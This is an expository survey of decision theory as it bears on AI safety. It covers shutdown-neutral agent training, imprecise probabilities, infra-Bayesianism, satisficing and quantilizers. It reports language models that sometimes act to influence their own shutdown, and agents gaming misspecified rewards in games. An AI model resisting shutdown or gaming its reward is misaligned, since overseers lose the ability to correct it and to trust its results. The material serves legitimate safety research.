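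Those are large changes, and both averages are well below one half, so the models had not just learned to answer at random. Still, if the models sampled their answers from these probabilities, Qwen would influence its shutdown about three times in ten, and Llama more than two times in ten. *Towards shutdownable agents* also includes control questions in which influencing shutdown had no downside or improved the score for every length. Qwen behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Llama still tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length, which suggests that it had learned to avoid influencing shutdown in general rather than the intended lack of preference.

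### The cost in performance

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the measure of usefulness misses a serious loss. It compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length, so an agent is not penalized for choosing a short run when a long one would have achieved far more. Thorstad gives the example of a gridworld in which runs last two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, yet both agents get the maximum usefulness score. Adding coins to the longer run doesn't make the neutral agent press the button more often, so the loss can grow without limit.

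The same happens with lotteries. If a late shutdown in the earlier example brought 1,000 coins instead of 10, the agent that declined to pay would expect 502 coins, while the one that paid would expect about 899. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. They cite, and plan to test, Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful because they act like maximisers convinced that they cannot affect how long they run. Acting this way may be good enough for a short, well-defined job, but it is a bigger handicap for an agent whose work depends on keeping itself running, such as a probe that must ration its battery.

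Thorstad also doubts that the sacrifice is necessary. Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog that would rather eat something nasty off the pavement may still drop it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, an AI system that cares what people want might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks, especially since the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. If developers can reliably train this attitude, they don't need an agent that is neutral about how long it runs.

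Thornley and his co-authors intend POST for cases where that training fails and the agent learns the wrong goals. They hope it will be easier to train an agent to have no preference about the length of a run than to give it good values, because developers can observe length exactly and reward it without error. They have not yet tested this by comparing how well POST and other safety training hold up in unfamiliar situations.

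## Deciding without a single probability

An agent with settled values may still have no grounds for saying how likely the outcomes are. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), reserved the word "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. The chance of rolling a six follows from the symmetry of the die. The chance that a house will burn down has to come from records of many similar houses. But a manufacturer considering extending his factory has no such records, because hardly any past decision resembles his closely enough. He can only estimate how the extension will turn out, and then estimate how far to trust his judgement.

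An insurer can pool thousands of houses, which makes fire losses a predictable cost, but the manufacturer has nothing to pool. Yet Knight conceded that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference in an isolated decision. The manufacturer will express his estimate as odds and act on them as he would on the odds of a die. Knight also accepted that, for someone who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls, the two colours are equally likely to be drawn.

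Milton Friedman rejected the distinction, writing that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event" (quoted in Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025, *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*). Savage's theorem supports this for anyone who obeys his axioms, but the claim can fail because some patterns of choice do not fit any probabilities.

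### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg described such a pattern in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion that nobody has revealed. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four possible bets:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
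| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know that exactly 30 balls are red. Many of the same people would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow, because they know that exactly 60 balls are black or yellow. Suppose they were maximising expected utility. The preference for red over black requires

P(black) < P(red) = 1/3

The other preference requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so

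P(black) > 1/3

No probability of black satisfies both. Changing the utility function doesn't help, because there are only two prizes. Someone who followed Knight and treated black and yellow as equally likely would give black a probability of exactly 1/3, and would have no preference in either case.

A credal set does fit these choices. It contains every distribution in which red has probability 1/3, black has any probability between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the rest. The chance of winning on red is 1/3 under all these distributions, while the chance of winning on black could be as low as 0. The chance of winning on black or yellow is always 2/3, while the chance on red or yellow could be as low as 1/3. A person who judges each bet by its lowest expected utility therefore chooses red, and then black or yellow. Ellsberg regarded the behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple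 rule could describe it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the pattern appears in many experiments, though some more recent ones suggest it is less common than previously assumed. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it without credal sets. In everyday life, people who offer bets often know something the other side doesn't, so subjects may act as if the experimenter could rig the urn. A person with ordinary probabilities who suspected rigging would also avoid betting on black. An experimenter could remove this suspicion by letting the subject choose whether black or yellow wins, since the urn cannot be rigged against both.

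No probability distribution fits these people's choices, but one would if they had a definite probability for black and simply couldn't put a number on it.

### Four rules for choosing

A credal set is a set of probability distributions. If every distribution in the set gives the same act the highest expected utility, the choice is easy. The decision rules differ in what they recommend when the best act depends on which distribution is used.

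Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules using one example. The chance that a coin lands heads is somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent, and an agent has six acts to choose from, with payoffs in units of utility:

| Act | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Expected payoff if P(heads) = 28% | Expected payoff if P(heads) = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
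| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

An act's expected payoff changes linearly with the chance of heads, so it is always lowest at one end of the range.

**Worst-case expected utility.** The agent gives each act the lowest expected utility it has under any distribution in the credal set C, and takes the act for which this is highest:

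max over acts a of min over p in C of E_p[u(a)]

Act 5 wins with 2.35, ahead of act 3 with 2.28. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its axioms in 1989.

**Maximality** is Sen's permissive rule with probability distributions in place of utility functions. The agent rejects an act only if a single other act does better under every distribution. Act 5 beats act 4 by 0.05 at one end of the range and by 1.10 at the other, and act 1 beats act 6 throughout the range. The agent therefore rejects acts 4 and 6 and keeps acts 1, 2, 3 and 5.

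**E-admissibility**, Levi's stricter rule, keeps an act only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Act 2 is best when the chance of heads is below 40 per cent, act 3 between 40 and about 67 per cent, and act 1 above that. Act 5 is never best, so only acts 1, 2 and 3 remain.

**Bewley's rule.** In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed that an agent should keep what it has unless some alternative is better under every distribution. An agent that holds act 1 or act 5 therefore keeps it. An agent that holds act 4 switches to act 5, and one that holds act 6 switches to act 1.

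Worst-case expected utility normally selects one act, even when the agent knows nothing about the coin. Maximality and E-admissibility can leave several acts, though fewer remain as the agent learns more. If the agent learned that the chance of heads was between 45 and 60 per cent, both rules would select only act 3. Bewley's rule selects the status quo unless another act is better under every distribution. But if the agent starts with nothing, all six acts are better under every distribution, and the agent needs another rule to choose among them.

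The rules also violate different axioms. The worst-case rule ranks all acts, so it satisfies completeness, but it violates independence, as the choices in Ellsberg's urn example do. Bewley kept independence and gave up completeness.

Troffaes leans towards E-admissibility over maximality because of act 5. If the agent chose act 2 with probability 20 per cent and act 3 with probability 80 per cent, its expected payoff would be 2.4 whether the coin landed heads or tails, which is more than act 5's 2.35. Randomising can hedge against an unknown coin or urn in this way. If the agent can randomise freely, maximality also rejects act 5, and the two rules agree. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) gives a set of axioms for each rule and proves that no other rule satisfies them, so anyone who disagrees about act 5 can look for the axiom they would reject.

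### Is the worst-case rule too cautious?

In Troffaes's example, act 3 has a higher expected payoff than act 5 whenever the chance of heads is above 35 per cent, which is most of the range. Choosing act 5 avoids a possible loss of 0.07 in expected payoff but gives up a possible gain of 0.35. The worst-case rule selects act 5 however implausible the bottom of the range may be, because the rule depends only on the least favourable distribution.

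Defenders can reply that the rule considers the worst distribution, not the worst outcome. Act 1 might pay nothing, but its worst expected payoff is 1.12. Similarly, an agent can leave the house even though a meteor might hit the agent, so long as every distribution in its set makes meteors very unlikely. This answers the charge of paranoia, but the agent's decisions still depend heavily on which distributions are in the set. An agent that adds far-fetched distributions as a precaution will soon be unable to do anything useful. It could instead weight each distribution by its plausibility, but averaging with those weights would reduce the set to a single distribution.

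### Inconsistency over time

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people must have precise probabilities, using two bets on a coin about which the agent knows nothing. Bet A loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Someone offers the agent A and then immediately B. The expected value of each bet could be anywhere from −10 to 15, so the agent may refuse both, even though accepting both would have guaranteed a gain of 5.

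Elga claimed that no decision rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found rules that do, and he acknowledged this in an erratum. For example, the worst-case rule forbids refusing both if the agent looks ahead. An agent that had accepted A would also accept B, because adding B turns a possible loss of 10 into a certain gain of 5. Foreseeing this gives the agent a reason to accept A. An agent that considers each bet separately would still refuse both. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that permit refusing both, and note that Elga's reasoning would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable.

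Looking ahead helps less when an agent learns something between decisions. Suppose a woman at Ellsberg's urn chooses the bet on black or yellow over the bet on red or yellow. She then hears that the ball isn't yellow. If she updates every distribution in her set by Bayes' rule, the chance of black now ranges from 0 to 2/3 and the chance of red from 1/3 to 1. She judges by the worst case, so she now prefers red and would pay a small fee to swap her bet for the one she turned down. Yet the news should not have changed her preference, because both bets paid the same on yellow.

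She could avoid this by sticking to her original plan, but then her choices would depend on the past, as they do under Thornley's rule for avoiding money pumps.

### Learning that widens the set

Learning usually narrows a range of probabilities, but it can also widen one, which statisticians call dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about whether a certain claim is true, but a friend does. He paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He tosses the coin. Before you look, the chance of heads is 1/2. You then see the claim facing up.

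The claim faces up if it is true and the coin landed heads, or if it is false and the coin landed tails. If x is the probability of the claim, Bayes' rule gives

P(heads | claim faces up) = ½x / (½x + ½(1 − x)) = x

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, so could the chance of heads. The same is true if the negation faces up. So you know before looking at the coin that whatever you see will make your precise opinion imprecise.

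The usual reply is that each distribution in the set has been updated correctly. If you were sure of the claim, seeing it face up would tell you that the coin had landed heads. People with different views about the claim would begin by agreeing on the chance of heads and end by disagreeing, and none of them would have made a mistake. This explains the widening, but an agent that follows the worst-case rule might still pay to avoid looking, because a ticket that pays £1 on heads has a worst-case value of 50p before the agent looks and nothing afterwards. Free information never has a negative expected value for an agent with a single distribution.

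The opposite problem is that an agent may fail to learn. If its probability for a hypothesis ranges from 0 to 1, that range will not change after any ordinary evidence. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of complete ignorance, but pointed out that nearly ignorant agents can learn. Suppose the range is from 1 to 99 per cent, and the agent observes something a thousand times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The bottom of the range rises from 1 to about 91 per cent. An agent with a credal set can therefore learn, provided that someone rules out the most extreme probabilities in advance.

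### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to build a theory of learning agents on sets of probabilities. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alex Appel, and they introduced it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), under the names Vanessa and Diffractor. They wanted to solve a problem with Bayesian learning, whose main guarantees assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent in the real world can't meet that condition, because the world is far more complicated than the agent and contains the agent. The introduction to a 2021 interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP adds another difficulty, that an environment may be able to simulate what the agent will do and treat it better or worse accordingly.

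An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. It might state that even-numbered days are always dry and leave odd-numbered days open. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all distributions that make even-numbered days dry. The true environment only has to belong to one of the hypotheses' sets, so the agent can learn a regularity without modeling everything else. But a set of distributions over listed outcomes still cannot represent outcomes that nobody has listed.

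In place of a prior, the agent has an infradistribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe it, for finite problems, as a set of "a-measures". Each one consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale factor λ and an offset b, and gives a payoff function f the value

a(f) = λ · E_μ[f] + b

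The agent gives each policy the lowest value that any a-measure in the set assigns to it, and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. When it has reasonable probabilities for its hypotheses, it can average over them, as a Bayesian would. Otherwise, it can put them all in the set and judge each policy by the hypothesis that gives it the lowest value.

An infra-Bayesian agent does not use a single probability distribution, but it still optimises. It considers many hypotheses, gives each policy a single score, and chooses the highest-scoring policy.

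The offset deals with inconsistency over time. When an observation rules out some histories, a Bayesian discards them. An infra-Bayesian agent adds to b what its policy would have earned in those histories. Take the woman who learns that the ball isn't yellow, and count a win as 1. Under the distribution that gives black probability q, yellow had probability 2/3 − q and both bets would have won on it, so the offset is 2/3 − q. Her two bets are now worth:

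Black or yellow: q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3

Red or yellow: 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, which is 1/3 in the worst case

The bets had these same values before the draw, so she keeps her ticket. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent updating rule in 1993. The newer contribution is the connection with reinforcement learning.

### Regret bounds

Theorists measure how well an agent learns by its regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. With set-valued hypotheses, theorists compare the agent's earnings with the best payoff that the correct hypothesis guarantees, because the hypothesis doesn't predict a higher one.

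Kosoy studied the simplest case in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts, and the agent pulls one arm per round. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a credal set instead of a fixed distribution. She proved two upper bounds on the regret of an algorithm called IUCB, one for the general case and one for cases with a gap between the best option and the rest. She also proved lower bounds, which limit how much better any other algorithm could do.

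*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory to problems with many steps. Some of its hypotheses specify one action in each state and predict only that, if the agent takes it, the expected reward plus an assigned value for the next state will be at least some number c. They predict nothing about other actions, whereas a complete model would have to give the probability of every result of every action.

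### The first working agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first reinforcement learning agent to use infra-Bayesian methods, and presented it at a workshop in 2026. It handles small problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. When they gave it a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

Aryal and colleagues then gave the infra-Bayesian agent two arms whose chances of paying out could change every round, perhaps under an opponent's control. Arm 1's chance was always between 30 and 70 per cent, and arm 2's between 40 and 80 per cent. The agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees at least 0.4 per round on average, and its greatest possible regret was lower than that of the Bayesian agents. But those Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge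 that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the permitted range would also pull arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent also learned nothing in this test. It would have stayed with arm 2 even if arm 1 had paid out more often for a long time, in case an opponent was setting a trap.

A further experiment allowed learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "safe" world there is nothing more to it. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent learned about the payouts in the ordinary way but assigned no probability to the world's being risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward:

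| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Its prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian, because it kept avoiding the better arm.

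The Bayesian agent's failure depends heavily on the prior that Aryal and colleagues gave it. The losses they report imply that, in a risky world, the trapped arm had about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull, which lowers its expected reward by 10. Without that risk, its expected reward is only 0.4 higher than the other arm's. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm ordinarily had the higher reward would therefore avoid the trapped arm if it thought the chance of a risky world was above 4 per cent, even if its estimate was inaccurate. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a probability for the risky world, but its designers still had to include that world among its hypotheses.

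Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The agent left the smaller prize whenever the predictor was accurate enough to make this worthwhile. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested how it chooses policies rather than how well it learns. The regret bounds for their agent still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and they have not yet extended it to decisions with several steps.

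## Good-enough choices and rules of thumb

Levi's rules and the rules for credal sets require less of an agent than expected utility theory does, but they still assume that the agent knows the available options and what each might lead to. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon questioned whether real people have even that information. The "economic man" of standard theory has wide knowledge of his circumstances, stable preferences, and enough computational skill to find the highest-ranked option. Simon wanted a theory for people with limited knowledge and limited computing power. According to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper, he introduced the theory's usual name, bounded rationality, in 1957.

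### Searching until something is good enough

Simon's alternative was satisficing, in which a person examines options one at a time and accepts the first that meets a standard, called the aspiration level. The level rises if satisfactory options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find.

One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price. One objection is that he would rather have 25,000 dollars than 16,000, though both are acceptable. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller may have to accept or refuse 16,000 before he knows whether anyone will offer more.

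Some numbers show how this compares with optimising. Suppose the seller gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere between £100,000 and £200,000. Each week costs him £2,000, and he can't go back to an offer he has refused. This is an optimal-stopping problem, and the solution is to accept any offer above a threshold r, at which one more week's wait would gain exactly as much as it costs. In thousands of pounds, the next offer exceeds r with probability (200 − r)/100, and when it does, the average excess is (200 − r)/2. So

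(200 − r)² / 200 = 2

which gives r = 180. Other thresholds do worse on average:

| Lowest offer he accepts | Average number of offers | Average price | Average price minus cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| £150,000 | 2 | £175,000 | £171,000 |
| £170,000 | 3.3 | £185,000 | £178,300 |
| £180,000 | 5 | £190,000 | £180,000 |
| £190,000 | 10 | £195,000 | £175,000 |

The optimiser also takes the first offer that is high enough, so you couldn't tell him from a satisficer by watching a single sale. They differ in how they set the threshold. To calculate it, the optimiser must know the cost of waiting and the distribution of offers, and be confident that the distribution won't change. A satisficer might aim for £170,000 because a neighbour got that much, which would cost him less than £2,000 on average.

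Now suppose the market has slumped without the seller noticing, and offers range only from £80,000 to £180,000. If he holds out for more than £180,000, he will never sell. A satisficer who starts at £180,000 and lowers his level by £3,000 after each refusal will sell after about eight offers and clear about £154,000 on average, compared with £160,000 for someone who knew the new range. An optimiser could also learn the range from the offers, but he would need probabilities for all the ranges he thought possible, and a much longer calculation. The satisficer has a smaller problem of the same sort, because he has to choose the size of the step, and too small a step would keep him waiting for months.

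A satisficer can also pursue several goals without combining them by setting a separate aspiration level for each, as Simon proposed. In the earlier example of three job offers, a woman who wants at least 3 for both security and craft takes C, the compromise that scored 4 on each, although Levi's stricter rule rejects it. She doesn't need an exchange rate between security and craft, but she does have to set the two levels and, if no job meets both, decide which one to lower.

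### Take-the-best

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed Simon's idea into the theory of ecological rationality. On this view, a rule of thumb, or heuristic, is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it, whether or not it follows from the axioms of decision theory.

Their best-known heuristic is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996) on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person knows some yes-or-no facts, or cues, about each city. The validity of a cue is

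v = R / (R + W)

where R counts the pairs of cities in which only the larger city has the cue, and W counts those in which only the smaller one does. Being the national capital had a validity of 1.00, hosting trade fairs 0.91, and having a football team in the top division 0.87.

The person checks the most valid cue first. If only one city has it, she guesses that city is larger and stops. Otherwise she moves on to the next cue, and if no cue separates the cities, she guesses at random. Suppose neither city is the capital or hosts trade fairs, but only the first has a top football team. She picks the first city, even if the second has a university, an intercity railway station and a state parliament.

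In some environments she loses nothing by ignoring those other facts. If the cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first cue that separates two cities always outweighs the later ones combined, so adding up the weights gives the same answer as take-the-best. When many cues matter about equally, she loses useful evidence by using take-the-best.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which gives every cue a weight, on 20 real data sets on subjects from house prices to how long mammals sleep. They fitted both methods to half of each data set and tested them on the other half. On the half used for fitting, regression got 77 per cent of answers right and take-the-best got 75 per cent. On the new half, take-the-best got 71 per cent right and regression got 68 per cent. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while regression used 7.7.

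How can a method predict better by using less information? Statisticians explain this by splitting a method's average squared error into

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the difference between the truth and a method's average prediction over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. Regression estimates many weights, so it can fit a complicated pattern, but in a small sample it also fits coincidences. Take-the-best estimates only the order of the cues. This makes it more biased but less sensitive to the sample, and with little data the reduction in variance can outweigh the added bias.

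Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that take-the-best is equivalent to Bayesian inference with an infinitely strong prior. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, with no prior. In all their simulations, a model between these extremes did better than either. So giving weak evidence a small weight is usually better than ignoring it, at least for someone who can do the calculation and knows roughly how strong the prior should be.

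### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

The same trade-off arises in investment. Under standard portfolio theory, an investor should choose the mix of assets with the best balance of expected return and risk. With 25 assets, this requires estimates of 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances. The 1/N rule of thumb requires no estimates, because the investor puts the same amount into each asset.

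Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns and found that none of the models did consistently better. Each month they estimated each model's inputs from the previous five or ten years, formed the resulting portfolio, and recorded its return over the following month. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return.

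For shares grouped by sector of the American economy, the standard optimised portfolio would have had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 if the investor had known the whole history in advance. With estimates from past data, its ratio was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for dividing the money equally (1/N). DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard model would need about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

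These figures are less surprising given how long it takes to estimate a share's average return accurately. Suppose a share's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An average over 25 years then has a variance of 400/25 = 16. An investor who assumes that all shares have the same expected return, and is wrong about this one by 2 points, has a squared error of 4. The historical average would do better only with more than a century of data.

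Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010, in *In Defense of Optimization*, that optimisation had done badly because returns were estimated from short recent periods. With longer histories, or even rough but plausible guesses, their optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares. The original result is still a serious warning about optimising with poor estimates. It does not count against having a single objective, because DeMiguel and colleagues judged equal shares by the same measures of risk and return as the alternatives.

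### Resource rationality

Defenders of optimisation can accept all this evidence and argue that people optimise subject to the cost of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a particular brain and situation as

h* = argmax over h in H of E[u(result)] − E[cost of using h]

where H is the set of heuristics that the brain can run. The cost includes time and attention that the person could have spent on something else. If the house seller had to spend £3,000 worth of effort to work out the optimal threshold, he would clear £177,000 on average, which is less than the £178,300 he would get by copying his neighbour's £170,000.

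The idea comes from AI research, where Russell and others defined a program as bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same hardware. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved the equation for people, so a person facing a decision can use a ready-made rule. They explain satisficing this way. Someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least 5 dollars may take the second without looking at the rest, because all its payoffs exceed 5 dollars. Andrew Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which gathering information takes time or effort.

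Lieder and Griffiths collect evidence that similar models explain real behaviour. Xavier Gabaix worked out which few variables a person with limited attention should consider, and found that his model predicted people's choices better than expected utility theory did. Other results fit less well. When people earn points for correctly judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, they gather more evidence before answering than would maximise their points per second. Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

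Critics object more fundamentally that nobody has the objective or the model of mental effort that the equation needs. To apply it, a researcher must decide what the person is trying to achieve, which mental operations are available, and how much effort each one takes. If people then think less than the model predicts, the researcher can raise the assumed effort of thinking until the model fits. The recommended procedure does include revising such assumptions when predictions fail, although Lieder and Griffiths want independent evidence for the constraints. Without good measurements of mental effort, the theory faces the earlier charge of triviality.

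The house seller is in a similar position. Comparing £177,000 with £178,300 requires the distribution of offers, which he doesn't know. Lieder and Griffiths also give a version of their equation in which the heuristic only has to be best given the information that the person, or evolution, has obtained. They accept that people may then need heuristics for choosing heuristics, but this leaves unexplained how people acquire those.

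### Davis on choosing a representation

In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Isaac Davis argues that resource rationality usually optimises too little. Researchers tend to fix how a person represents a problem, work out the ideal Bayesian answer, and then look for a way to approximate it with less computation. But for many common problems, even an approximate answer takes an impractical amount of computation. Some non-Bayesian rules also do better than approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources. Davis therefore proposes a "pluralistic" account of bounded rationality that considers different representations together with different algorithms.

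His example is an observer who watches a shopper take a few steps through a mall and wants to predict the next one. The observer might memorise the routes that shoppers take and make each prediction with a single lookup. Or she might represent the shopper's aims, such as the items on a shopping list. With k aims that could each take M values, an exact prediction requires about Mᵏ calculations. She could also imagine random shoppers until one matches the steps she has seen, and use that shopper's next step as her prediction. On average this takes 1/P attempts, where P is the probability of the observed steps, and each attempt involves k + t random choices for a walk of t steps.

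Suppose there are six aims with ten possible values each, and the walk has four steps. Exact calculation takes about a million operations. Imagining shoppers takes about 10,000 random choices to produce one guess if the observed steps had a probability of 1 in 1,000, and about 10 million if they had a probability of 1 in a million. In the second case, exact calculation takes less work. The best algorithm therefore depends on the representation and on how surprising the evidence is, so a theorist who fixes either the algorithm or the representation in advance may miss the best combination.

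Memorised routes look cheapest of all until the observer visits another mall, where they are useless. Knowing what a shopper likes would still help there, and even in an airport. Davis includes this by scoring a representation r across all the tasks t that someone might face:

EU(r) = Σₜ P(t) · U(r, t) − C_mem(r) − C_learn(r)

The last two terms measure the resources needed to store the representation in memory and to learn it. Limited memory can also be a reason to answer at random.

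Despite its name, this account has a single objective. The mind may use many representations and algorithms, but the formula gives each representation one score, so Davis's agent is not pluralist in the sense used here. He concedes that the formula has the same weakness as the theories he criticises. It requires a probability for every future task, although the aim was to explain how people cope with tasks they never expected. Finding the best representation may also be intractable, and Davis asks what the account would then explain. He tentatively answers that people store representations that have worked before and adjust them a little at a time. This is a plausible way for a mind to develop useful habits, but those habits may not be the best available.

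Davis suggests a test. If people switch from exact calculation to random guesses as a problem grows, their answers should suddenly become more variable at some point.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a form of satisficing for AI systems whose objectives leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger with a system designed to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its utility function doesn't penalize crashes.

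Taylor's quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over actions, D, that its designers trust, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps those that make up the top fraction q of D, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 1 it simply samples from D, and as q approaches zero it comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest expected utility among those possible under D.

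A satisficer can act as a quantilizer. In the original market, a seller who takes the first offer above £190,000 gets a random draw from the top tenth of offers, just as a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would. The two match only because the offers arrive in random order. A satisficing machine that searched in some other order might begin with an extreme plan and stop there. It might even build a maximiser, since a maximiser could meet almost any standard. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid this if D makes building a maximiser improbable. But a quantilizer's standard is relative, so it will take an action from the top tenth even if all of those are poor.

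Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the utility function leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. When the quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions, it has to scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Since the rest make up a fraction q of D, no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q. Writing Q for the quantilizer's distribution,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

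Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q

Suppose one offer in a hundred comes from a fraudster who will never pay, and each fraud counts as a harm of 1. The expected harm under D is 0.01, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected harm of at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, which it reaches only if all the fraudsters bid in the top tenth. A seller who collected every offer and took the highest might be cheated every time, because someone who doesn't intend to pay can always bid more.

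A quantilizer still optimises, within a limit on how far it may depart from D. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on each action's probability has a higher expected utility. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that adding a penalty for unusual actions to the utility function would not give the same protection. An agent that maximised the combined score would usually settle on one action, and that action might carry all the hidden harm.

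### Where the bound fails

The bound is useful only if actions drawn from the trusted distribution rarely cause disaster. If people acting normally cause a disaster 20 per cent of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a bound of 2, which is no use because a probability can't exceed 1. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when they face the same kind of choice repeatedly. A quantilizer that makes three separate decisions, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it is under D. Quantilizing once over whole plans would restore the factor of 10, but the designers would then need a trusted distribution over those plans.

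The proof also assumes that the utility function leaves out only harms. Suppose nine in ten of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the others have a hidden harm of 90, so the hidden effects average zero. If the harmful actions rank highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will always choose one of them. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating D has any guarantee. If the harms are limited and the benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating D or optimising, never from a quantilizer in between.

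Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games in which the reward differed from what the designer wanted:

| Game | What earned the reward | What the designer wanted | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Moving forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
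| Video Pinball | The game's score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

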